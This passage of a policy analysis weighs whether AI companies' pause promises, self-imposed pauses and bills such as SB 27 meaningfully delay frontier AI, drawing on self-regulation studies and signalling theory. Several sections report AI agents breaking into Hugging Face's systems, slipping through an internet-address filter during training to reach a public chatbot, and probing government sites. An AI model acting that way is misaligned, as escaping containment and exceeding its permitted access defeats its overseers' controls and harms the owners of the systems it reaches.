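The evidence that members did *worse* is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox used a method that removes lasting differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. That method estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is a weak test. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The models explain only a small part of the variation in progress, and emissions data don't measure whether members had fewer accidents or managed their suppliers better.

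King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear industry. Another scholar had judged that industry's safety institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had fewer companies, and the institute could pass its findings to a government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge each company.

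The chemical industry later moved in that direction. An industry representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

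### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which companies follow through on commitments to regulate themselves, using American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under a US Environmental Protection Agency programme, a facility could commit to finding, reporting and correcting its own violations. They examined whether facilities that made this commitment then complied better with the law.

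Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's existing wish to behave well, but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

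The result about threats could hold even if King and Lenox are right to blame the lack of sanctions for Responsible Care's failure. A company threatened on its own may promise whatever will end the threat, while regular inspection of a whole industry makes a broken promise likely to be discovered. But facilities chose whether to commit, so those that promised under threat may simply have been worse run.

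All of this evidence is about pollution, which a factory can reduce without falling behind its competitors. An AI company has more to gain from breaking a promise to slow down, and outsiders would find the breach harder to detect. Voluntary pacing will therefore probably do no better than Responsible Care did, unless independent inspectors have access to every frontier company.

### What companies did about the 2023 White House commitments

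In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting their weights from theft and reporting on what the models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

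The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, and Apple scored lowest at 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average there as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. The scores it lists for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, largely because companies that make no such products passed automatically. Two researchers scored everything separately and at first agreed on only 76 per cent of the answers, because much of the wording was vague.

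The larger problem for a planner is that the scores don't measure whether companies changed what they did. Every company got credit for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies do anyway to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, showing whether the commitments changed what they did.

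Some evidence suggests that the commitments had an effect. OpenAI (2023) presented its plan for a Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous models, in an October progress report on the commitments. But none of the eight commitments limited compute, staff or training, so a company could have scored 100 per cent without slowing down.

### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic and OpenAI made stronger promises in their own rules. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces an August 2026 letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta keep their companies' promises. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. OpenAI said the same year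 that it would "halt further development" of models with critical capabilities until it had strong safeguards.

Anthropic had already weakened its promise by the time Sanders quoted it. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, committed the company to delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the world could end up less safe. This argument is reasonable, since a company that isn't in the lead adds little net delay by pausing. But the policy leaves Anthropic to decide whether the conditions hold.

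OpenAI's wording changed less. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, which ruled out the top category, "critical". The second version, from April 2025, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development" once a model reaches the critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. The company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a board committee. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection.

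OpenAI had to apply this rule in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was developing. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

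This is the clearest case of a company slowing down and citing its own rule as the reason. But it is hard to tell how much the rule mattered, because OpenAI already had strong reasons to tighten its security. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems only weeks earlier, although Astra was not involved in that attack. *The Pacing of the Frontier* adds that Altman still meant to release Astra soon. Less than two weeks after the Astra announcement, OpenAI said that its framework was out of date and that it was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new version could be stricter, but a planner can't rely on a promise to delay if the company can rewrite it in the same month it first applies.

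### Compliance with SB 53 and the European code

SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework, which remains in force, includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

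If that is accurate, the two sets of rules required OpenAI to write things down but not to be more careful than it already was. Companies like to make such claims, so an outsider should want evidence. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the older document may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. Before relying on a promise to halt, a planner should check whether it is in the document the law covers or the one the company can change as it likes.

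A breach is hard to prove when a company writes its own rules, because it can later explain what it meant by them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods.

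The European code, published in July 2025, offers a rough comparison group. Most leading American developers signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. But the AI Act applies to Meta too, so a difference between Meta and the others would show the effect of signing the code, not the effect of the law. The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies only in August 2026, and California's first public summary of the serious incidents that developers report to the state is not due until 2027. The public record so far consists mainly of documents that companies have published, which is policy on paper in Bromley and Powell's sense. Nothing in it suggests that either set of rules has delayed a training run.

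### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Three events in 2026 each interrupted part of a frontier company's work. They are useful as natural experiments, which are events that change what one company does without a researcher arranging it. The best natural experiments originate outside the company, because the change then depends less on the company's own plans.

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic is the best of the three by that standard. According to Lawfare, it took the company's two most advanced models away from customers from 12 June to 1 July. But such an order doesn't by itself stop training, and if Anthropic's staff could still use the models internally, capability research lost very little.

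The order could have slowed research by reducing Anthropic's revenue. Suppose the two models brought in $10 billion a year. Nineteen days without them would cost about $520 million, or 3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised spending on compute. If the company cut its compute spending by the whole amount, it would lose about five days of algorithmic progress over the following year under the growth model used earlier. It more likely covered the loss from other funds.

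Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 just over four months after the order ended, and the model set the record on Epoch AI's index. This is consistent with the withdrawal having no effect on later models, but the withdrawal may have delayed Fable 5.2 by a week or two. OpenAI can't serve as an unaffected comparison because it had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### OpenAI's pause of reinforcement learning

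On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some training after the Hugging Face attack. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did no reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During that time it strengthened its research environments, attacked them itself to find weaknesses, and expanded monitoring. It had since restarted smaller runs, but its largest planned run was still on hold.

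Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's other research and product work continued during the pause. Lifland estimated that Anthropic lost 5 to 7 per cent of normal progress through its postponement. If OpenAI's pause had a similar effect, the two weeks would have set it back by about a day.

The hold on the largest run could matter more than the two-week pause that made the headlines. OpenAI gave no date for restarting the run, and outsiders don't know when it was originally due to start. A hold in August would not delay a run planned for October, but a run planned for late July would already have been several weeks late when the company made its announcement.

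The cause is also unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face attack, the first results on Astra and rapid progress in the company's internal research as reasons for urgency. A company that pauses because its newest models are unusually strong may well release a strong model soon afterwards. Comparing that release with the old trend would then make it look as if the pause had not slowed progress, or had even sped it up.

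### OpenAI's pause in September

The next pause was shorter but much broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped that run and later decided to stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

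*OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) says that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The run where the problem occurred did stop for 11 days, but most of the affected work seems to have stopped for only about six. The company decided on the wider halt hours after a disclosure it made on Friday 25 September, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

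The wider halt set OpenAI back by at most about six days, because its researchers could still write code, analyse old results and work with weaker models. The delay to AI worldwide was probably smaller, because other developers kept going. No government had ordered the halt, and Condon reports that President Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to pause again as new problems appeared.

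The changes OpenAI made before restarting may slow it more than the pause did. In November it reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that models must pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and again before release. If these precautions made its research 2 per cent slower, OpenAI would lose about seven days of progress a year for as long as they lasted.

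We can't tell from OpenAI's releases after the two pauses whether the pauses caused any delay. By early November Epoch AI had given GPT-6 Astra a score of 169, then the highest on its index, and by mid-November a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. Astra came out within about three months of OpenAI's promise to slow it down. That was late only if OpenAI's internal plans from July had set an earlier date. The four organisations that now have assessors inside the company could ask to see those plans, and to see the current ones before the next pause.

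## Judge what the measure signals and what follows from the signal

A measure that adds only a few days can still matter a great deal if it changes what other people do next. Rivals may take one company's pause as evidence that they can afford to slow down too. Lawmakers may take the same pause as evidence that they don't need to act. The calculation used earlier for disclosure laws therefore applies to any small measure, except that the indirect part can also be negative:

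expected delay = direct delay + (change in the chance of a later measure × delay from that later measure)

For small measures, the indirect effect can easily outweigh the direct one. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days. If it also made a later one-year delay one percentage point less likely, it would lose 3.65 days on average, more than it gained. A 14-day waiting period, which delays TED-AI by about four weeks, could lower the chance of a one-year delay by 7 points and still gain slightly more time than it lost.

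### What makes a signal informative

Economists have studied how people can show that they mean what they say. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could identify productive workers when every applicant claims to be productive. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. A course that takes the less productive workers *t* units of effort takes the others *t*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has taken the course and 1 to everyone else.

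Taking the course therefore raises anyone's pay by 1. Less productive workers skip it if *t* is more than 1, and productive workers take it if *t* is less than 2. Between those values, employers can tell who is productive by who took the course, even if it teaches nothing. If *t* is below 1, everyone takes it and employers learn nothing.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that wants others to believe it will slow down. Its action is informative if:

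cost to a sincere company < gain if others believe it < cost to an insincere company

An expensive action can still fail this test. Leaving a tenth of its chips idle for two weeks would cost Anthropic about $70 million. If that persuaded Congress to drop a bill that would have cost the company $1 billion, it would be a good investment whether or not the company meant to slow down.

### Four kinds of cost

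CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. It uses four categories, which come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is expensive to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are costs the sender pays at the start, whatever it does later. An example is building test facilities.
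- Installment costs fall due later, such as the cost of verifying AI systems year after year.
- Reducible costs are also paid at the start, but the sender can recover some of the money depending on how it behaves. CSET gives investment in more interpretable models as an example.

One of CSET's cases was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released a similar product. CSET counted the lost revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. But the delay was a poor guide to what the company did later. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities. Anthropic later released models that it described as frontier models.

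Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why even expensive signals can mislead. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They say that leaders and their aims change, and that a country with much more powerful AI might no longer care about penalties that seem large today. They also argue that sunk and installment costs work badly as signals, because an aggressive country gains more than a restrained one from appearing harmless, so it will pay the same costs.

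Much of this also applies to companies. The company most eager to race has the most to gain if a gesture persuades lawmakers to drop a compute cap, so it may be willing to give up more to make that gesture than a careful company would.

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. For example, a developer could deposit $2 billion with a trustee and forfeit the money if it started a large training run before an agreed date. But the deposit would be too small if starting early were worth $3 billion, and near superintelligence there might be no company that could afford a large enough deposit.

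The table applies these ideas to four things AI companies do.

| Signal | What an insincere company loses by sending it | What would make it more informative |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to pause later | Nothing now, and perhaps some reputation later | A trigger that outsiders control and a large deposit or fine |
| A pause now | The progress it gives up, which may be only a few days' worth | Stopping all capability research, not just one training run |
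| Moving researchers to safety | Their capability work, minus whatever AI agents take over | A minimum period before they can move back |
| Publishing compute shares | Very little, unless someone can check the figures and punish false ones | Independent audits and a fixed definition of capability research |

Promises are especially weak when the company can rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, and its new policy committed it only to matching competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". But a promise to slow down is only needed when a company is under pressure to keep going, and competitors who are ahead are the most obvious source of that pressure.

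Published compute shares are informative mainly because of the figures. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how "fakeable" a signal is, meaning how easily someone can send it without doing what it is supposed to show. It also considers how a signal's meaning can change once people have an incentive to exploit it. If regulators reward companies for devoting a small share of compute to capability research, companies will look harder for ways to report a small share.

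### Why restraint now is easier to believe

Westover argues for slowing down now partly because it shows that a company is serious. He doubts that anyone will believe a company that promises to stop once the situation becomes dangerous. He also worries that a pause that depends on some future danger, and so has no set date, could surprise governments and other companies and leave them too little time to reach an international agreement.

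Spence's condition partly supports him. A company that wants to race gives up what it values most when it stops capability research, while one that would prefer everyone to slow down gives up less. A pause therefore distinguishes between them better than an equally expensive donation would, but only if the company loses real progress. If the six-week postponement set Anthropic back two or three days, even a company determined to race might accept that in return for a better reputation. Three months without any capability research would be much more convincing, but it could use up the company's whole lead.

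Even a long pause is weak evidence of what a company will want in two years, for the reasons Patell and Guest give. It is better evidence that the company is able to stop, which rivals negotiating a joint slowdown also need to know.

### How small measures could lead to larger ones

Many supporters of small measures hope they will make larger ones easier. A company that has paused once knows which jobs to halt and how to restart them safely. Officials can point to a modest rule as a precedent when opponents call a stricter one impossible. Auditors can learn to read chip logs while their mistakes still have minor consequences. Rivals that have kept a small agreement have some reason to trust each other with a bigger one. Company reports can give lawmakers the evidence they need to write a better law.

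OpenAI's pauses are consistent with this. The September halt covered far more work than the August pause of reinforcement learning, and experience from the August pause may have made it easier. But a new incident prompted the September halt, so OpenAI might have done the same without that experience.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had become stricter by 2002, 13 years after it began. AI planners who expect takeoff within a few years can't wait that long.

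Some people support a measure mainly for the bargaining power it would give them. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Aaron Regunberg, who defends a moratorium on new data centres as the only leverage to force democratic control over AI. Holly Buck objects that a moratorium would not halt AI development, only change where it happens and who can use AI. Both could be right, since a moratorium might get companies to negotiate without delaying AI development. For that to happen, the moratorium would have to be expensive for companies, and its supporters would have to be willing to lift it in exchange for something better.

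### How small measures could prevent larger ones

People who hear that independent evaluators now examine every frontier model may assume that someone would stop a dangerous one. Westover fears that safety cases would give this kind of false reassurance by becoming a stamp of approval. Small measures can also use up political attention, because a legislature that has just passed an AI law may not return to the subject for years. If an early pause lets a rival catch up without any visible benefit, opponents can use it as an argument against the next pause.

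Companies may also accept some rules only because they don't expect to have to stop. Many scaling policies and testing rules require a company to stop if a later test shows that a model is dangerous. A company can support such a rule while expecting to argue later that the evidence is too weak or that stopping would help a less careful rival. If it does have to stop, it can make the smallest repair that lets it resume. This deferred stopping can make a measure popular and also keep it from adding time for safety research.

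Events in 2026 partly support this worry. OpenAI did stop twice, which is some evidence that such commitments are not completely empty. But each time it made repairs and restarted much of the work within about two weeks. A short stop may have been the right response to those problems. Neither pause shows what a company would do if it found a danger it didn't know how to fix.

Leahy and Gabe, who want all progress towards artificial general intelligence to stop, complained that scaling policies made a stop harder to argue for. They wrote that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme position, and that people kept telling them most of the AI safety community disagreed with stopping. They said safety advocates who privately favoured a stop were lying when they promoted something weaker. One commenter replied that a person can honestly campaign for a $15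 minimum wage while preferring $20.

That reply answers the accusation of lying, but if campaigners never mention $20, legislators may still think that $15 would satisfy them. Supporters of a small AI measure can reduce this risk by saying publicly what they want next, as the AI Futures Project does.

Weak measures don't always prevent stronger ones. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), officials had reportedly cut the testing period from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

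### The dispute over Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

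Independent evaluators would assess the companies and their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The department would then have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking it.

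The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. State legislatures and courts could not have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, though he prefers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

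Suppose states have a 15 per cent chance of adopting a rule that delays dangerous capabilities by a year, and displacement by a federal law cuts that chance to 5 per cent. The federal law would then remove about 36 days of expected delay, so it would have to add at least that much itself to avoid a net loss. A power to block models only in an imminent emergency probably wouldn't add enough unless courts used it often or for long periods.

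Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language because policymakers had asked to see them that way. It left out some newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, and took its risk thresholds from existing Californian law. Cimino also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law unless it limits regulation somewhere, so a federal law might have to override some state rules to pass at all.

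Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it in court. He adds that an evaluator the company chose may be the government's only source of information about what is happening inside. He has the better argument about emergencies, because a court can lift a mistaken block but can't undo a loss of control. Anthropic's concern about abuse is also reasonable, given the Commerce Department's order in June.

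The confidential draft may be no better a signal of what Anthropic wants than a public essay. The company didn't write it to impress the public, but it may have been an opening offer. Amodei said in December that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. CSET warns that not all signals are intentional, and the draft may reflect the views of the company's federal affairs team more than those of its chief executive.

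Public criticism did have some effect. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised by 20 October to revise the draft. Cimino said the revision would make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. In November, Amodei's outline for a federal law included pacing. The backlash may have contributed to its inclusion, but he had already argued for pacing in September.

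### Signs that a measure will lead to something stricter

An evaluator can look for several signs in the text of a measure without having to guess anyone's intentions.

**Automatic tightening.** If a waiting period rises from 14 days to 60 on a fixed date unless legislators vote to stop it, opponents have to win a vote to keep it at 14. Without that date, supporters would have to pass a second law to lengthen it. Westover's proposed ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research would tighten without another vote, because the permitted models would fall further behind the frontier every month.

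A pause promise is stronger when its trigger is outside the developer's control. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises both leave important judgements to the company's own leaders. A calendar date, a compute total or an outside evaluator's test result would be harder to dispute. The trigger also needs a definite consequence. "Training stops for 30 days after an agent escapes its test environment" is a much stronger rule than "the company will review its safeguards after an escape".

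A useful test is to ask what powers or data a regulator would still have if the measure ended tomorrow that it didn't have before. It might have a legal right to enter companies, inspectors who know their systems, or two years of comparable compute figures. A voluntary pause may leave nothing behind unless the company publishes what it stopped and what it lost as a result. The leaked draft would have created a register of evaluators, but it would also have removed powers from the states and given the Commerce Department no way to set standards.

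Nobody has shown that these signs predict stricter AI rules. There have been few measures to study, and the incident that prompts a small measure may later prompt a larger one, so it is hard to tell whether the small measure helped. Forecasters could collect better evidence with little effort by estimating the chance of a binding compute cap shortly before and after each small measure passes. Without such evidence, the range for the indirect effect should include negative values, and a safety plan that needs an extra year shouldn't rely on a small measure to provide it.

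## Two full assessments: California's SB 27 and the White House accord

In December 2026 a California senator introduced a bill that would limit how much computing power the largest AI companies use to improve their models. Ten weeks earlier, six companies had signed an accord at the White House, promising better internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on research, while the bill would limit research directly but may never become law.

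### What SB 27 would require

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. The bill would impose two limits from 1 April 2027. The first would cap the compute a covered developer could use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents, at a set percentage of its total. The second is a waiting period after each change to a model's weights. During this period, staff could not use the model to automate frontier research or use its output to materially improve how the company designs or trains frontier models.

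Both limits apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Becker said this would cover the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could slow AI progress in other ways and set a safety compute floor. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Covered developers would also have to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" that include their models' capabilities, how they divide their compute, and staff surveys on how much AI speeds up the work.

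Lifland and colleagues support the bill and hope that it might gain about a year. Their group, the AI Futures Project, advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, on it, and the two groups are still in discussions. A second opinion on the estimate would therefore be useful, although their analysis also lists eight weaknesses in the bill, several of them serious.

### Whether the limits would reach the research

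SB 27 passes that check in principle, because a compute cap and a waiting period both take away inputs AI development depends on. Whether it passes in practice depends on a number the bill leaves blank and on an exemption for smaller models.

The cap on the share of compute used for capability research is left blank. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 66 per cent of its compute for capability research, counting the customer conversations it trains on. A 70 per cent cap would not affect it, but a 15 per cent cap would make it cut that compute by more than three quarters. The length of the waiting period is also blank. Anthropic has already promised a 14-day wait for its frontier-advancing models, so a 14-day rule would add little in Anthropic's case.

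Lifland and colleagues worry more about the exemption for smaller models. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its AI research with models below that threshold. They think a newly trained small model can probably already outperform the larger models that would be old enough to use under a waiting period of several months.

The threshold arithmetic used earlier can check this. A new model trained with 10^25 operations matches one trained *t* months earlier with 10^25 × *g*^(*t*/12) operations, where *g* is the yearly gain in training efficiency. The table shows the largest older model that a new exempt model could match.

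| Waiting period | Sixfold gain a year | Sixtyfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 6 months | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 9 months | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

If the best models took about 7 × 10^25 operations to train, which is Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, the exemption would defeat a six-month wait only at the faster and more disputed rate. At the sixfold rate, the older model would still be better after nine months. So the exemption may weaken a 60- or 90-day wait less than the forecasters fear. But small models are cheaper to run, a company could train them on the outputs of larger models once the wait was over, and the older models' advantage would shrink every year.

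The compute cap would be weaker if experiments on small models did not count as frontier research. A company could then leave all of them out of its total, and the cap would mostly limit its largest training runs.

The exemption also affects who the law covers, because only research on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion. A company could therefore avoid the law by moving enough of its research to smaller models. This would be hard for the biggest developers. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. If it used 66 per cent of that on capability research, like Larsen and Dean's example company, it would spend about $12 billion a year on such research and have to move more than nine tenths of it. A developer that spends $1.5 billion would need to move only a third.

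### A low, a middle and a high estimate

An estimate needs a capability and a date. The calculations below use the Superhuman AI Researcher, which automates AI research completely, and an assumed arrival date of 1 September 2027 without the bill. That date is consistent with forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, whose medians range from May 2027 to later that year. Many other people expect this capability to arrive later.

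In the high estimate, the bill takes effect on 1 April as planned, with a 15 per cent cap, a 90-day wait and no exemption for small models. Companies obey it. The cap cuts research compute 4.4-fold, which makes progress about 3.2 times slower by the method used earlier. Five months of work remain on 1 April, so the cap adds:

(3.2 − 1) × 5 = 11 months

Lifland estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay this milestone by about two months. The wait would add less on top of a cap, and even less if it started in April, so one extra month is a reasonable allowance, which brings the total to about a year. This agrees with the forecasters' optimistic figure but doesn't independently support it, because the slowdown factor and the dates come from the same group.

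In the middle estimate, legislators need until 1 July and settle on a 30 per cent cap. Companies actually use 36 per cent, because some research goes unreported. Compute for research then falls by a factor of 1.8, progress slows by a factor of 1.6, and only two months of work remain when the law takes effect. The cap adds about five weeks, and a 60-day wait might add another.

In the low estimate, the bill takes effect in January 2028 or never.

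| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2028, or never | 1 July 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| Cap | Any | 30 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Compute really used for capability research | 66 per cent | 36 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Work left when the law starts | None | 2 months | 5 months |
| Slowdown | None | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
| Delay from the cap | None | 5 weeks | 11 months |
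| Extra delay from the waiting period | None | 1 week | 1 month |
| Total | None | About 6 weeks | About a year |

The low estimate is plausible. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that Californian bills usually take effect the following January. A law that has to work within 6 to 12 months needs an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, or another route such as the state budget or an executive order. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), 12 weeks before the planned start. In those weeks legislators would have to fill in the blanks, hold hearings and win the votes, and the new governor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign.

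A law that took effect in January 2028 could still delay TED-AI, the later milestone at which AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. The waiting period would have most of its effect on that milestone.

### Which clause matters most

The next table starts from the high estimate and weakens one thing at a time. It leaves out the waiting period, so the starting point is 11 months.

| Change to the high estimate | Delay from the cap |
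|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| The law starts on 1 July 2027 | 4 months |
| The law starts in January 2028 | None |
| The cap is 30 per cent | 4 months |
| The cap is 50 per cent | 1 month |
| Exempt work on small models takes another 15 per cent of compute | 4 months |
| Companies choose a favourable way to count operations | 7 months |

The start date matters most, since starting the law nine months late removes the whole benefit. The size of the cap matters almost as much. For comparison, the estimated benefit of the unweakened version ranges from about 6 to 14 months because it is uncertain how strongly compute affects progress.

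Someone who expects the same capability in September 2028 should rank the clauses differently. They would have 17 months of work left in April 2027 and eight in January 2028, so the late start would shorten the delay by about half. A 50 per cent cap would shorten it by almost nine tenths, which makes the percentage the most important thing for legislators to decide, given that forecast.

The last row of the table needs some explanation. Lifland and colleagues point out that the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has equal numbers of two chips that are equally useful for research, but its method counts twice as many operations for one as for the other. By doing its research on the chips with the lower count, the company can use 22.5 per cent of its chips for research and report 15 per cent. The method is also unfair to companies with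 only one kind of chip, which can't do this. Larsen and Dean's common unit, hours on an H100 or the equivalent, would leave less room for such choices if the regulator set the conversion rates.

The three estimates are not equally likely. Suppose, as a guess, that the high one has a 10 per cent chance, the middle one 30 and the low one 60. The expected delay is then about seven weeks, and three quarters of it comes from the high case. On those odds, supporters would gain more delay from a small increase in the chance of a strict, early law than from an equal increase in the chance of a weak one.

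### Rivals and workarounds

The high estimate narrowly passes the check on foreign rivals. If the best Chinese developer is six months behind, it has 11 months of work left on 1 April. If half of its speed depends on copying American models, a cap would slow it too, and it would reach the capability after about 17 months, at almost the same time as the American leader. If it could continue at full speed without copying them, it would need only 11 months. The worldwide delay would then be six months instead of a year, and a Chinese company would have the capability first.

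American companies that the law doesn't cover offer another way around its limits. Lifland and colleagues note that a startup could use a covered developer's newest model for AI research without any wait, and that this work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. Their main worry is that frontier developers would end up with the results, for example if the startup sold them or a large company bought the startup. Legislators could reduce the problem by making a developer count research that customers do for it under contract, though informal arrangements would be harder to detect.

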